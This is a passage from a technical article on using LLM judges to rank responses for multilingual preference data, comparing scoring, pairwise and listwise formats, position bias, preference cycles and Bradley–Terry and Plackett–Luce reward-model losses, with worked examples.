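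The total of 23 overstates how well the judges were checked, because a paper counts even if it checked only one language. One paper built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers without any check used judges on low-resource languages. One of these used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on how many languages GPT-4o covers. Another covered 18 languages, including Telugu and Bengali, and treated the judge's preferences as the correct answers.

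Studies that did check this give some reason for concern. The survey cites work by Watts and colleagues in which people and models agreed less when scoring single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia, and even less when a response depended on cultural detail. In another study it cites, GPT-4 tended to give high scores where people disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet.

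The survey covers only papers that use a model to evaluate text, not those that use one to label data, so Okapi is outside its scope. Okapi would have been among the papers with no check if the survey had included it.

### Whether newer models need the detour

Translating into English was reasonable in 2023, because ChatGPT was much weaker in other languages. The advantage of English has shrunk since then. On MM-Eval, the gap between English and Telugu was 20 points for GPT-4o, 17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The most accurate judge in Yin's experiment, DeepSeek, also lost the least accuracy in Chinese.

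Better models translate better, so fewer facts will be lost in translation. But even a better translator can't give English a second word for "you" or make the bee joke work. As rankers improve, translating into English helps less, while some of the losses remain. Stronger models also write better candidate responses, so the ranking depends more often on small differences of tone and style, which translation tends to remove.

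A model ranking Spanish, German or Chinese responses in 2026 should normally read them in the original language, though its instructions can stay in English. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) takes this approach, partly to keep translation quality from influencing the judge.

*Gained in Translation* (2026) describes a way to use English in ranking without translating the responses. The judge receives a correct solution in English and two responses in their own languages, and chooses the response closer in meaning to the solution. Okapi could have tried something similar with little extra work, because it already had an English answer to every instruction. But a model wrote those answers, and some were surely wrong. The method also suits maths problems better than requests for poems, where a good response may look nothing like the reference.

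It is less clear whether translation would help with Telugu, Kannada and Nepali. A 15-point gap leaves room for it to help, but Mehrabi and colleagues' results from African languages suggest that it may not. The ranker could also judge correctness from the English and naturalness from the original, but none of these studies tried that. A project that translates should at least check the translations. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025), which also scores answers after translating them into English, used GPT-5 and Qwen to check that a random sample had kept its meaning.

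The effect of translation may also differ from one ranker to the next. When Mehrabi and colleagues translated the instructions into the language of the text, Gemma's average score rose by 0.83 points and Aya's fell by 0.32 on the same material. So a project can't assume that a prompt that worked for ChatGPT will work for its own ranker. It could test this by having a few speakers of the language rank perhaps 200 sets of responses, running the ranker on the same sets with and without translation, and keeping whichever version agrees with the speakers more often.

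## Asking for scores, pairs or a full ranking

A project can ask an AI ranker to score responses one at a time, choose the better of two, or put a whole set in order, as Okapi did. Researchers call these formats pointwise, pairwise and listwise. They differ in cost and in the kind of bad labels they produce.

### Calls, orderings and typical failures

The table gives the number of calls to the ranker that each format needs for K responses to one instruction.

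| Format | Calls for K responses | K = 4 | K = 7 | Typical failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score each response alone | K | 4 | 7 | Tied scores |
| Compare every pair once | K(K − 1)/2 | 6 | 21 | Position bias, preference cycles |
| Rank the whole list | 1 | 1 | 1 | Position bias, truncated lists |

Scoring avoids position bias among the responses because the ranker sees only one at a time. But it can produce ties, and two responses with the same score give no preference label. On a scale from 1 to 5, four responses can be scored in 625 ways, only 120 of which have no tie. With seven responses, at least two of the 21 pairs must tie, and many more will if the ranker gives mostly 4s and 5s.

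Comparing pairs forces a choice each time, but the choices may contradict each other. The ranker might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is called a preference cycle. Four responses make six pairs, so there are 64 possible sets of choices, and only 24 of them match a ranking. With seven responses, there are about 2.1 million possible sets and 5,040 rankings. Pairwise comparison also requires the most reading, because the ranker has to read each of the K responses K − 1 times. Okapi would have needed about 6.6 million comparisons instead of 1.09 million rankings.

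A ranked list can't contain a cycle, and it contains ties only if the prompt allows them. But the ranker has to choose among 24 orderings of four responses, or 5,040 orderings of seven, in a single reply. The prompt can present the responses in just as many orders, and the order may influence the result. The developer may have to cut long responses to fit, and the ranker may leave a response out of its reply.

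### Scoring and ranking compared in Chinese

In March 2023, a few months before Okapi, Ji, Gong and colleagues at the Chinese property company Beike compared two of these formats using ChatGPT (*Exploring ChatGPT's Ability to Rank Content*, 2023). They assembled 3,000 Chinese prompts and collected a response to each from five models: ChatGPT, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a large and a small version of the open model Bloomz, and a seven-billion-parameter model of their own.

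Three people independently ranked the five responses to each prompt, and the team averaged their rankings. The rankers came from a pool of 129 colleagues, and 30 experienced software developers ranked the responses to coding prompts. ChatGPT judged the same responses in two ways, by scoring each one alone from 1 to 5 and by ranking all five together. In both cases, the team instructed it not to explain its answer.

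Ji and colleagues measured agreement with the human rankings in two ways. The top-choice rate is the share of prompts on which ChatGPT and the people put the same response first. Guessing would give 20%. Spearman correlation compares the whole order. For each response, take the difference d between its two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. For n responses without ties, the correlation is

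ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

which for five responses is 1 − Σd²/20 and ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. When a single prompt has a correlation of 0.5 and no ties, ChatGPT and the people agree on six or seven of the ten pairs.

| Type of prompt | Number | Spearman, scored alone | Spearman, ranked together | Top choice, scored alone | Top choice, ranked together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
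| Standard language tasks | 600 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 61% | 45% |
| Brainstorming | 611 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 82% | 38% |
| Writing | 605 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 75% | 26% |
| Open questions | 584 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 55% | 27% |
| Maths | 106 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 59% | 43% |
| Code | 494 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 70% | 36% |
| All | 3,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 68% | 35% |

Overall, the correlation barely changes between the two formats, while the top-choice rate halves. This is possible because swapping the best two responses makes the top choice wrong but only lowers the correlation to 0.9 if the rest are ranked correctly. If ChatGPT always placed the two weakest responses correctly and ordered the other three at random, the average correlation would be 0.8, but the top choice would be right only 33% of the time.

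Something like this probably happened with the writing prompts, where ranking the responses together gave a correlation of 0.62 and a top-choice rate not far above guessing. ChatGPT rated both Bloomz models well below text-davinci-003. But its ratings showed only a small gap between its own responses and those of text-davinci-003, where people saw a large one. It also rated the team's own model about as highly as text-davinci-003.

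That explains how a good correlation can go with a poor top-choice rate, but not why scoring did so much better on the top choice. Ji and colleagues attribute the lower correlations for brainstorming, writing and open questions mainly to truncation, because five responses together exceeded the length limit and the team had to cut them. Truncation would damage the top of the ranking most if the best responses were also the longest. Truncation is a less convincing explanation for maths, code and the standard language tasks, where ranking the responses together gave a higher correlation with the human order but still a lower top-choice rate.

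Ties may account for much of the remaining difference. Suppose people rank five responses A, B, C, D, E, and ChatGPT scores them 5, 5, 5, 1, 1. Tied responses share their average rank, so the rank correlation is 0.87. ChatGPT's top choice matches people's if any response with the highest score counts, but only a third of the time if the tie is broken at random. A full ranking has only one first place, so it can't gain matches this way. Ji and colleagues do not explain how they counted ties, so the fall from 68% to 35% is weak evidence that ChatGPT is half as good at picking the best response when it ranks a list.

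The correlation matters more for Okapi, because its reward models learn from all six pairs in a set, not only from the winner. On that measure, a single ranking call did nearly as well as five scoring calls. Truncation should also have been rare, since Okapi's responses were short. But Ji and colleagues used responses from five models ranging from ChatGPT to a seven-billion-parameter Bloomz, which are easier to rank than four responses from the same small model.

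Ji and colleagues suggested using ChatGPT's judgments as initial preference labels for a reward model, which is close to what Okapi later did. Scores could also have provided these labels, but they would have been a poor way to compare responses across Okapi's 26 languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* found that scores for individual responses vary more with the language than choices between two responses do.

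### Position bias

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues measured how much the order of two responses could change ChatGPT's judgment. They used 80 questions, each with a response from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot. They asked ChatGPT to score both responses from 1 to 10 and then give an explanation, and told it not to let the order affect its judgment. They then swapped the responses and asked again.

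With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its response came first and 82.5% when it came second. Swapping the order changed the result for 66 of the 80 questions. GPT-4 had the opposite bias. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna won 51.3% of the time in first place and 23.8% in second, and swapping the order changed the result for 37 questions.

The bias was weaker when one response was clearly better. When Wang and colleagues compared Vicuna with the weaker Alpaca-13B, GPT-4's result changed for only four questions, although ChatGPT's still changed for 42. The same bias may have affected Okapi's rankings, because its ranker was probably a similar version of ChatGPT and the four responses it ranked were often close in quality. Wang and colleagues did not test lists of four, so their rates do not apply directly to Okapi.

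Position bias can be mistaken for ordinary randomness, so it helps to measure them separately. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses three measures, in both pairwise and listwise formats. Repetition stability is how often a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt. Position consistency is how often it picks the same response after the responses are reordered. Preference fairness is whether its changed verdicts favour one position.

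Stronger models have much less position bias on standard tests. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. For 17 of them, they measured the flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two responses are swapped. They used MT-Bench, which has everyday chat questions, and JudgeBench, which has harder items with objectively correct answers.

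| Judge | Flip rate on MT-Bench | Flip rate on JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the same models might do better with it on.

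Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study. Its reliability on repeated MT-Bench runs was 0.992, where 1 is perfect, because it favoured the same position every time. A developer who checks a ranker by repeating an identical prompt would miss this bias. Minimax M2.7 would have looked nearly unbiased in a count of first-position wins, because it chose the first and second positions almost equally often, but its verdict flipped on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs.

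A model whose verdicts rarely change with the order of the options on standard benchmarks may still be inconsistent on close calls. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took 1,858 experiment designs from machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one planted flaw, typically changing about 2% of the text. Models had to pick the sounder design. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when shown a pair in a single order, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs, so its verdict changed with the order on roughly 46%. The newer Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs.

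These pairs are harder than most, partly because Ebadian and colleagues removed those that several models had solved in both orders. Still, Opus 4.6 flipped on nearly half of them, compared with 2% to 4% of standard pairs. A developer whose candidate responses all come from one model should measure the flip rate on those responses.

The direction of the bias also varies from one model to another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), a study of how judges rate summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that depended on the order of the summaries. Of these, 794 consistently favoured the second summary and one favoured the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 such verdicts, with a much weaker lean towards the second. A developer therefore can't reuse one ranker's correction for position bias with another ranker.

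### Shuffling, swapping and asking for reasons

Shuffling the responses before each call requires no extra calls and keeps position bias from favouring one source, but each label still depends on the order of the responses in that call.

Scoring a pair in both orders and averaging the scores can correct individual labels. Suppose a judge would give response A an 8 and response B a 7, but adds two points to whichever comes second. With A first, A gets 8 and B gets 9, so B wins. With B first, B gets 7 and A gets 10. The averages are 9 for A and 8 for B, which restores A's one-point lead. The bonus cancels out exactly only if it is the same in both orders.

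Wang and colleagues tested averaging together with a second remedy, having the judge explain its assessment before giving scores. An explanation written after a score cannot improve it. Three of the researchers had labeled each of the 80 comparisons as a win, tie or loss for Vicuna, and the table shows how often each method matched the majority label.

| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
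| Scores first, then reasons | 44.4% | 52.7% |
| Reasons first, then scores | 52.6% | 56.5% |
| Reasons first, average of three replies | 53.2% | 58.7% |
| Reasons first, average of six replies | 55.6% | 60.9% |
| Reasons first, three replies in each order | 58.7% | 62.5% |

The last two rows use the same number of replies, so the difference between them comes from swapping the order. That difference is only three percentage points, or two to three of the 80 questions. The gain from putting reasons first is larger for ChatGPT, at about eight points. For comparison, the individual researchers matched the majority 71.7% of the time on average, although their own votes counted toward that majority.

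ChatGPT was also more accurate when it named the better response or called a tie than when it scored both. Without any remedy, its accuracy rose from 44.4% to 50.2%, and swapping the order of the responses changed its results for 50% of questions instead of 82.5%. When it gave its reasons first and replied three times in each order, its accuracy reached 60.3%.

Some evaluation tools do not let the judge write at all. They compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first word of the reply, much as Bai and colleagues did for their harmlessness labels. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that this exaggerates position bias. Across five small open models, it identified 924 pairs on which a judge would not naturally have begun its reply with a verdict. On those pairs, swapping the order of the two responses flipped the first-word verdict 89.7% of the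 time, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its reply. But accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, so the shortcut is a bigger problem for measuring bias than for choosing the better response.

Developers can also decide which labels to keep by swapping the order of the two responses and checking whether the verdict changes. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched JudgeBench's correct answers on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it changed. The verdicts that changed were about as accurate as random guesses, so a developer loses little by dropping them or recording a tie.

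Two calls cover both orders of a pair, but covering every order of a list takes 24 calls for four responses and 5,040 for seven. A compromise is to rotate the list, so that four calls show responses 1 to 4 in the orders 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123, and each response appears once in every position. Rotating the lists for Okapi would have required about 4.4 million rankings. Asking for short reasons before each ranking would have made the replies longer but added no calls.

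### Ranking seven responses more than once

Ranking a long list is appealing because one call produces many pairs. Nectar, a dataset from researchers at Berkeley, contains 183,000 chat prompts with seven responses each, which gives about 3.8 million pairs, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. The responses came from models including GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 ranked each set of seven once. Comparing every pair in a separate call would have taken 21 times as many calls, or 42 times as many if each pair were shown in both orders.

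The Berkeley team knew that GPT-4 tended to favour the first response, so it used pairwise comparisons in random order as part of the ranking process. It then trained a reward model on the rankings and used that model to train a chatbot, Starling-7B. The developers' notes in Ollama's *starling-lm:7b-alpha-q6_K*, a downloadable copy of the chatbot, list a score of 8.09 out of 10 on MT-Bench. GPT-4 supplied both the training preferences and the test grades. The score also reflects everything else in the training, not just the ranking format.

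Devine's multilingual experiment followed the Nectar method but repeated each ranking with the responses in shuffled order. Few responses ranked first all five times, partly because several good responses can be almost interchangeable. If three responses all correctly name Paris as the capital of France, even people would struggle to agree on the best one.

Devine used the repeated rankings to decide which prompts to train on. Kendall's W measures how well several rankings of the same items agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. To calculate it, add up the ranks each response received and see how far these totals spread around their average. If S is the sum of the squared distances from that average, then for m rankings of n responses without ties,

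W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

Take three rankings of the four salt responses from earlier:

| Response | First ranking | Second ranking | Third ranking | Total of ranks | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (simple and true) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| B (true, textbook language) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| C (cheerful and false) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| D (restates the question) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 3 |

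The average total is 7.5, S is 35, and W is 35/45, or about 0.78. The rankings agree well, mostly because D always comes last. Identical rankings would have given totals of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and a W of 1.

The Borda count in the last column combines the rankings into one order. With four responses, first place earns four points, second place three, and so on down to one. Response A wins with 11 points although it came first only twice. For each prompt, Devine used the response with the most points as the good example and the one with the fewest as the bad example. Devine then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on these pairs without a separate reward model.

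| Training data | Prompts | Average MT-Bench score in six languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 0 | 7.42 |
| All prompts | 2,714 | 7.71 |
| Most consistent 75% | 2,018 | 7.78 |
| Most consistent 50% | 1,350 | 7.91 |
| Most consistent 25% | 674 | 7.84 |
| Random half | about 1,350 | 7.47 |

The consistent half did better than the full set. The random half is the most useful comparison because it was the same size as the consistent half, and it scored 0.44 points lower on average and lower in every language. Choosing prompts on which GPT-4 agreed with itself seems to have helped a good deal.

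However, GPT-4 also graded the trained models, so training on the consistent half may have been particularly effective at making them match GPT-4's preferences. Results were less clear on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test with fixed answers and no AI judge. The starting model averaged 66.4% over 12 languages, and training on all the data lowered this to 53.5%. Models trained on the most consistent quarter and three quarters scored 66.9% and 66.2%, but the model trained on the most consistent half, which did best on MT-Bench, scored only 60.2%. If consistency were all that mattered, its score should have fallen between the other two. Devine reports only one model for each amount of data, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

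The filter also changed the mix of languages. It kept 27 of the 94 Spanish prompts and 42 of the 97 English ones, but 57 of the 78 Greek prompts and 53 of the 85 Hebrew ones. The quality of the seven models may have varied more in Greek and Hebrew, which would make their responses easier to rank. A team building a dataset like Okapi's could end up with far more data in some languages than in others unless it filtered each language separately.

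A ranker can be consistent and still inaccurate. Shuffling exposes errors that depend on position, but a ranker that always places longer responses first will do so in all five rounds, and Kendall's W will be high. Repetition is also expensive, as Devine's 2,714 prompts needed 13,570 usable rankings, about ten for each training pair in the best-performing half.

### When preferences go round in circles

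Pairwise comparisons can also be inconsistent, because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had models judge every pair among four responses and found such cycles in 5.0% of sets for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in 62.5% of sets. But in a dataset of Okapi's size, even the models' rates would mean between 55,000 and 90,000 sets with contradictory labels.

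Liu and colleagues attribute most cycles to random error, but they accept that some occur because the judge applies a different standard to each pair. A judge could prefer the simple salt answer to the textbook one because a child can follow it, the textbook answer to the fish story because it is true, and the fish story to the simple answer because it is more fun. They acknowledge that their method may therefore remove valid preferences.

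A low cycle rate isn't always a good sign, because a judge can avoid cycles by declaring more ties. With one prompt, Qwen3-32B produced cycles in 2.3% of sets and was right on 76.8% of comparisons. A prompt that pushed it to pick winners raised the cycle rate to 6.7% and the accuracy to 85.7%. Okapi's single ranking per set could not contain a cycle, so the lack of cycles is no evidence that ChatGPT's preferences were consistent.

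Cycles also make it risky to compare each response only with one fixed baseline, a common way to save calls. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* examined this shortcut for ranking whole chatbots and found that the order depended on the baseline. An earlier version of GPT-4 ranked above GPT-4o when the baseline was Claude 3 Opus, but below it when the baseline was Llama 3 70B.

Liu and colleagues fix this by finding an order that fits most of the verdicts and discarding those that contradict it. The procedure repeatedly places responses that no remaining response beats at the front, and responses that beat no remaining response at the back. If a cycle prevents this, it picks the response with the highest number of wins minus losses. Each response's score is then its wins minus its losses among the verdicts that were kept.

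Discarding inconsistent verdicts works better with more responses. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, then A, B and C each have two wins and one loss, so we can't tell which verdict in the cycle is wrong. In simulations with random errors, 76% of the discarded verdicts were wrong with eight responses and 92% with twelve.

The same study compared the three formats in training. Qwen3-32B judged responses during reinforcement learning, and its judgments served directly as rewards. The table shows the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, averaged over five runs.

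| Source of the reward | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| Scores for single responses | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Rankings of the whole list | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| Share of pairwise comparisons won | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| Pairwise comparisons with cycles removed | 52.9 | 52.5 |

Pairwise comparison did best for both models, and ranking the list came second. The gaps are modest given that results for the same method typically varied by about a point between runs. The pairwise methods also used many more calls to the judge. The order was different on the first turn of MT-Bench, where the 14-billion-parameter model scored 7.93 after training on single scores, 7.58 with ordinary pairwise comparisons and 7.33 with list rankings.

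## How a ranking trains a reward model

Whichever format a project chooses, a ranking contains no scores, but a reward model has to produce them. For example, ChatGPT's ranking of the four responses to the Indonesian question about sea salt contains only the ranks 3, 1, 4 and 2. The reward model scores the four responses, a formula turns those scores into the probability of the choices ChatGPT made, and training adjusts the model to raise that probability.

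### Six pairs and their loss

The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, deals with one pair at a time. If two responses have scores a and b, the probability that the ranker prefers the first is

P = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 0.7 gives the higher-scoring response about a 67% chance, or odds of two to one, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds.

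The loss for a pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the ranker's choice. The loss is close to zero if the model scored the winner far above the loser, and large if it scored the loser higher. Suppose that partway through training the reward model gives a score of 1.2 to Response 2 (the simple, true answer), 0.5 to Response 4 (the textbook answer), 0.1 to Response 1 (the fish story) and −0.8 to Response 3 (the restated question).

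| Preference label | Difference in score | Probability | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response 2 over Response 4 | 0.7 | 66.8% | 0.403 |
| Response 2 over Response 1 | 1.1 | 75.0% | 0.287 |
| Response 2 over Response 3 | 2.0 | 88.1% | 0.127 |
| Response 4 over Response 1 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 0.513 |
| Response 4 over Response 3 | 1.3 | 78.6% | 0.241 |
| Response 1 over Response 3 | 0.9 | 71.1% | 0.341 |

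The mean loss is about 0.319. A model that gave all four responses the same score would have a loss of 0.693. If a programmer misread the four ranks as the order of the responses, the same scores would have a loss of 1.385, and training would begin to reverse their order.

Training on a pair pushes its two scores apart in proportion to 1 − P. The model barely separates the textbook answer from the fish story, so that pair gets more than three times the push of the simple answer and the restated question.

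Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to all four scores would not change the table. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove that a different constant can be added for each instruction without changing the predicted preferences or which language model is best to train. So scores of 1.2 for an answer about salt and 3.0 for a recipe don't show which answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI set the overall level for InstructGPT by shifting the scores so that its labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

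### How many pairs to take from one ranking

Each of the four responses appears in three of the six pairs. In a ranking of nine, each would appear in eight pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, the reward model was trained on each response up to eight times in a single pass and overfitted, meaning it began to memorise the training examples instead of learning a pattern that held for new ones.

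OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together, as a single item in a training batch. The model scores each response once, reuses that score in every pair, and is adjusted once for all the pairs combined. This saves a lot of computation and, according to Ouyang and colleagues, greatly improved accuracy on comparisons kept out of training. The loss is also averaged over the pairs. Otherwise, an instruction with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four, because it yields more pairs.

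Okapi trained one reward model for each language and base model, 26 for BLOOM and 14 for LLaMA. Each began as a copy of the fine-tuned model for that language, so it could already process the language before it learned to score responses. Training used the pairwise loss and the AdamW optimizer for two passes over the data, with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00001. Lambert says a single pass is most common, again to avoid overfitting.

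*Okapi* defines a training example as an instruction with two responses sampled from the ranked set, but does not give the number of pairs drawn from each ranking. Using one pair per ranking would mean 42,000 examples per language and about 1,300 training steps. This would avoid most of the repetition of responses, but leave five of the six labels unused. Using all six pairs would mean 252,000 examples and about 7,900 steps, and every response would appear six times over the two passes unless the team kept each ranking's pairs together. OpenAI had found that less repetition than that could cause overfitting.

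### Fitting the whole order at once

A reward model can also train on the ranking without splitting it. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the ranker picks the best of the four responses, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. If r₁ to r_K are the scores from first place to last, the probability of the ranking is the product, for k from 1 to K, of

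e^(r_k) / (e^(r_k) + e^(r_(k+1)) + … + e^(r_K)).

The same four scores give the following probabilities.

| Choice | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Response 2 from all four | 50.9% |
| Response 4 from the remaining three | 51.5% |
| Response 1 from the last two | 71.1% |
| The whole ranking | 18.6% |

The probability is about 0.186, compared with 0.042 if the model gave all 24 orders the same chance. The loss is again the negative logarithm of this probability, about 1.68. With only two responses, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry formula.

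Multiplying the six probabilities in the pairwise table gives a lower result, 0.148. This is partly because the pairwise calculation treats the labels as six separate choices, which leaves some probability for preference cycles that a ranking can't contain. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that one response ranks above another is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, whatever else is on the list. Splitting a Plackett–Luce ranking into pairs therefore leads to the right scores, but it counts six related labels as independent evidence.

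*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares splitting each ranking into pairs with fitting the whole ranking at once. Both methods converge on the true scores as the number of rankings grows, but when there are many rankings, fitting them whole gives estimates that vary less, so it needs fewer rankings for the same accuracy. The proof assumes that the ranker follows the Plackett–Luce model and that the true score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, whereas a real reward model usually also adjusts its features during training. The Berkeley team behind Starling-7B used a loss that fits the whole ranking.

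The assumption about the ranker can fail when responses are nearly identical. Suppose three responses are equally good, but two are copies of each other. The ranker keeps the copies together, and places the third response first half the time and last half the time. The pairwise loss correctly gives all three the same score, because each response beats each of the others half the time. But the Plackett–Luce loss is lowest when the third response scores about 0.25 below the copies. Okapi's sets of responses could easily include near-copies.

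Experiments haven't settled which loss is better. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna rank sets of three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how far the task had progressed. They trained one kind of reward model on the full rankings and another on the pairs implied by rankings of the same size, then used each to train the robot. They also tried asking GPT-5.6 Luna to compare single pairs. One of the two ranking-based methods had the highest success rate in two of the three tasks. Plackett–Luce reached 86% with the best of several ranking sizes, but no one size was best everywhere.

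The theory is also less one-sided than Zhu and colleagues' result suggests. Katkuri and colleagues cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who showed that longer rankings can make learning more efficient under Plackett–Luce. In practice, however, Lee, Yi and Oh got better results with less computation by splitting the rankings into pairs. A team with Okapi's data could reasonably use either loss. If it splits the rankings, keeping all the pairs from a ranking in the same batch is simple, and clear evidence supports it.

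A reward model can fit the rankings well and still produce a poor language model. Zhu and colleagues also constructed cases in which always choosing the response with the highest fitted score gives poor results, however many comparisons there are. The scores are accurate for common kinds of response, but a rare kind may by chance get a score so high that it is chosen over better responses. They correct for this by lowering the scores of responses that resemble few others in the data. They suggest that the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, which both InstructGPT and Okapi used, can serve a similar purpose.

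### How much better one response is

Suppose a careful reader would score four responses 10, 9, 2 and 1 out of 10, and another four 10, 3, 2 and 1. Both sets have the same ranking and therefore the same six pairwise labels. Plackett–Luce also uses only the order, so it treats both sets the same way.

ChatGPT's ranking doesn't show how far apart the responses are, which matters because reinforcement learning raises the average score. In the salt example, a language model could always give the textbook answer and score 0.5, or give the simple answer half the time and the fish story the other half and average 0.65. But the scores 1.2, 0.5, −2 and −3 fit the same order, and with them, mixing the two averages −0.4, which is worse than always giving the textbook answer. Whether training encourages an occasional falsehood therefore depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

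A reward model can learn something about how far apart two responses' scores should be when the ranker's choices are inconsistent. If a ranker puts simple explanations above textbook ones in 67% of similar cases, the loss is lowest when the simple explanation scores 0.7 higher. If it always puts the simple one first, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, from 0.313 at a difference of 1 to 0.007 at 5. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that with error-free labels the learned distances depend on which pairs are in the data and which kinds of function the reward model can represent. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), which concerns image generators, adds that one mistaken comparison can push down a candidate that is fairly good for its set.

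Pukdee and colleagues also study a case in which the distances are finite but still do not measure quality. A ranker picks the best of N responses, and the training pair sets this winner against another response drawn separately. When there are many possible responses and none is common, their formula for the learned difference between two responses reduces to

(N − 1) × ln(F₁ / F₂),

where F₁ and F₂ are the shares of possible responses that each one beats. With N = 4, a response better than 90% of the others ends up about 1.76 above one better than 50%. With N = 2, the difference is 0.59. The actual gap in quality does not appear in the formula. A response scores much higher than another because many possible responses fall between them, even if all of those are almost equally good.

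Picking winners from larger sets makes each comparison clearer but leaves fewer comparisons among middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend large sets when labels are scarce and smaller ones when labels are plentiful or generating responses is the main expense. Using all the pairs from a ranking, as InstructGPT did, at least keeps the comparisons among middling responses.

Several methods record the strength of a preference instead of leaving the reward model to infer it. Meta used ratings for its language model Llama 2. The loss becomes −ln σ(a − b − m), where the margin m grows with the difference between the ratings. In Lambert's example, ratings of 5 and 2 make m equal to 3. A score difference of 2 then gives a loss of 1.313 instead of 0.127, so training keeps widening the score difference. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger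 scale.

Another option is to train on probabilities, as Anthropic did with its harmlessness labels. If the label is "67% for A" instead of "A", the loss is lowest when A's reward is 0.7 higher than B's, and a wider gap raises it. This gives every pair a finite target, but it only helps if the ranker's stated probabilities are reasonably well calibrated.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals that people give without being asked, such as how quickly they choose. People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong, but some people are faster than others, so the method compares times only within similar groups, such as one person's choices. It sorts each group's comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds a dummy item with a fixed value of zero at the end. A Plackett–Luce loss trains the score differences to follow that order, with the largest difference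 for the fastest choice and all of them above zero. With only one comparison in a group, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Randomly reassigning the response times removed this advantage, so it came from the information they carried about preference strength. For language-model data, Kaufmann and colleagues also used agreement between annotators as the signal of strength.

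For an AI ranker, agreement between repeated rankings is probably a more useful signal than reply time, which depends on things like the length of the text. A project that repeats each ranking in shuffled order, as Devine did, can already measure agreement. In the three sample rankings from the previous section, A beats D every time but beats B only twice, which suggests that the gap between A and D is larger than the gap between A and B. Okapi ranked each set only once, so its data can't show agreement.

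### A reward model that reads the whole group

The reward models described so far score each response separately, even though they were trained on comparisons. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a translation reward model that takes all the candidates as input together. As in Okapi, the labels came from a language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked two to four candidates for each of about 18,800 Chinese–English examples.

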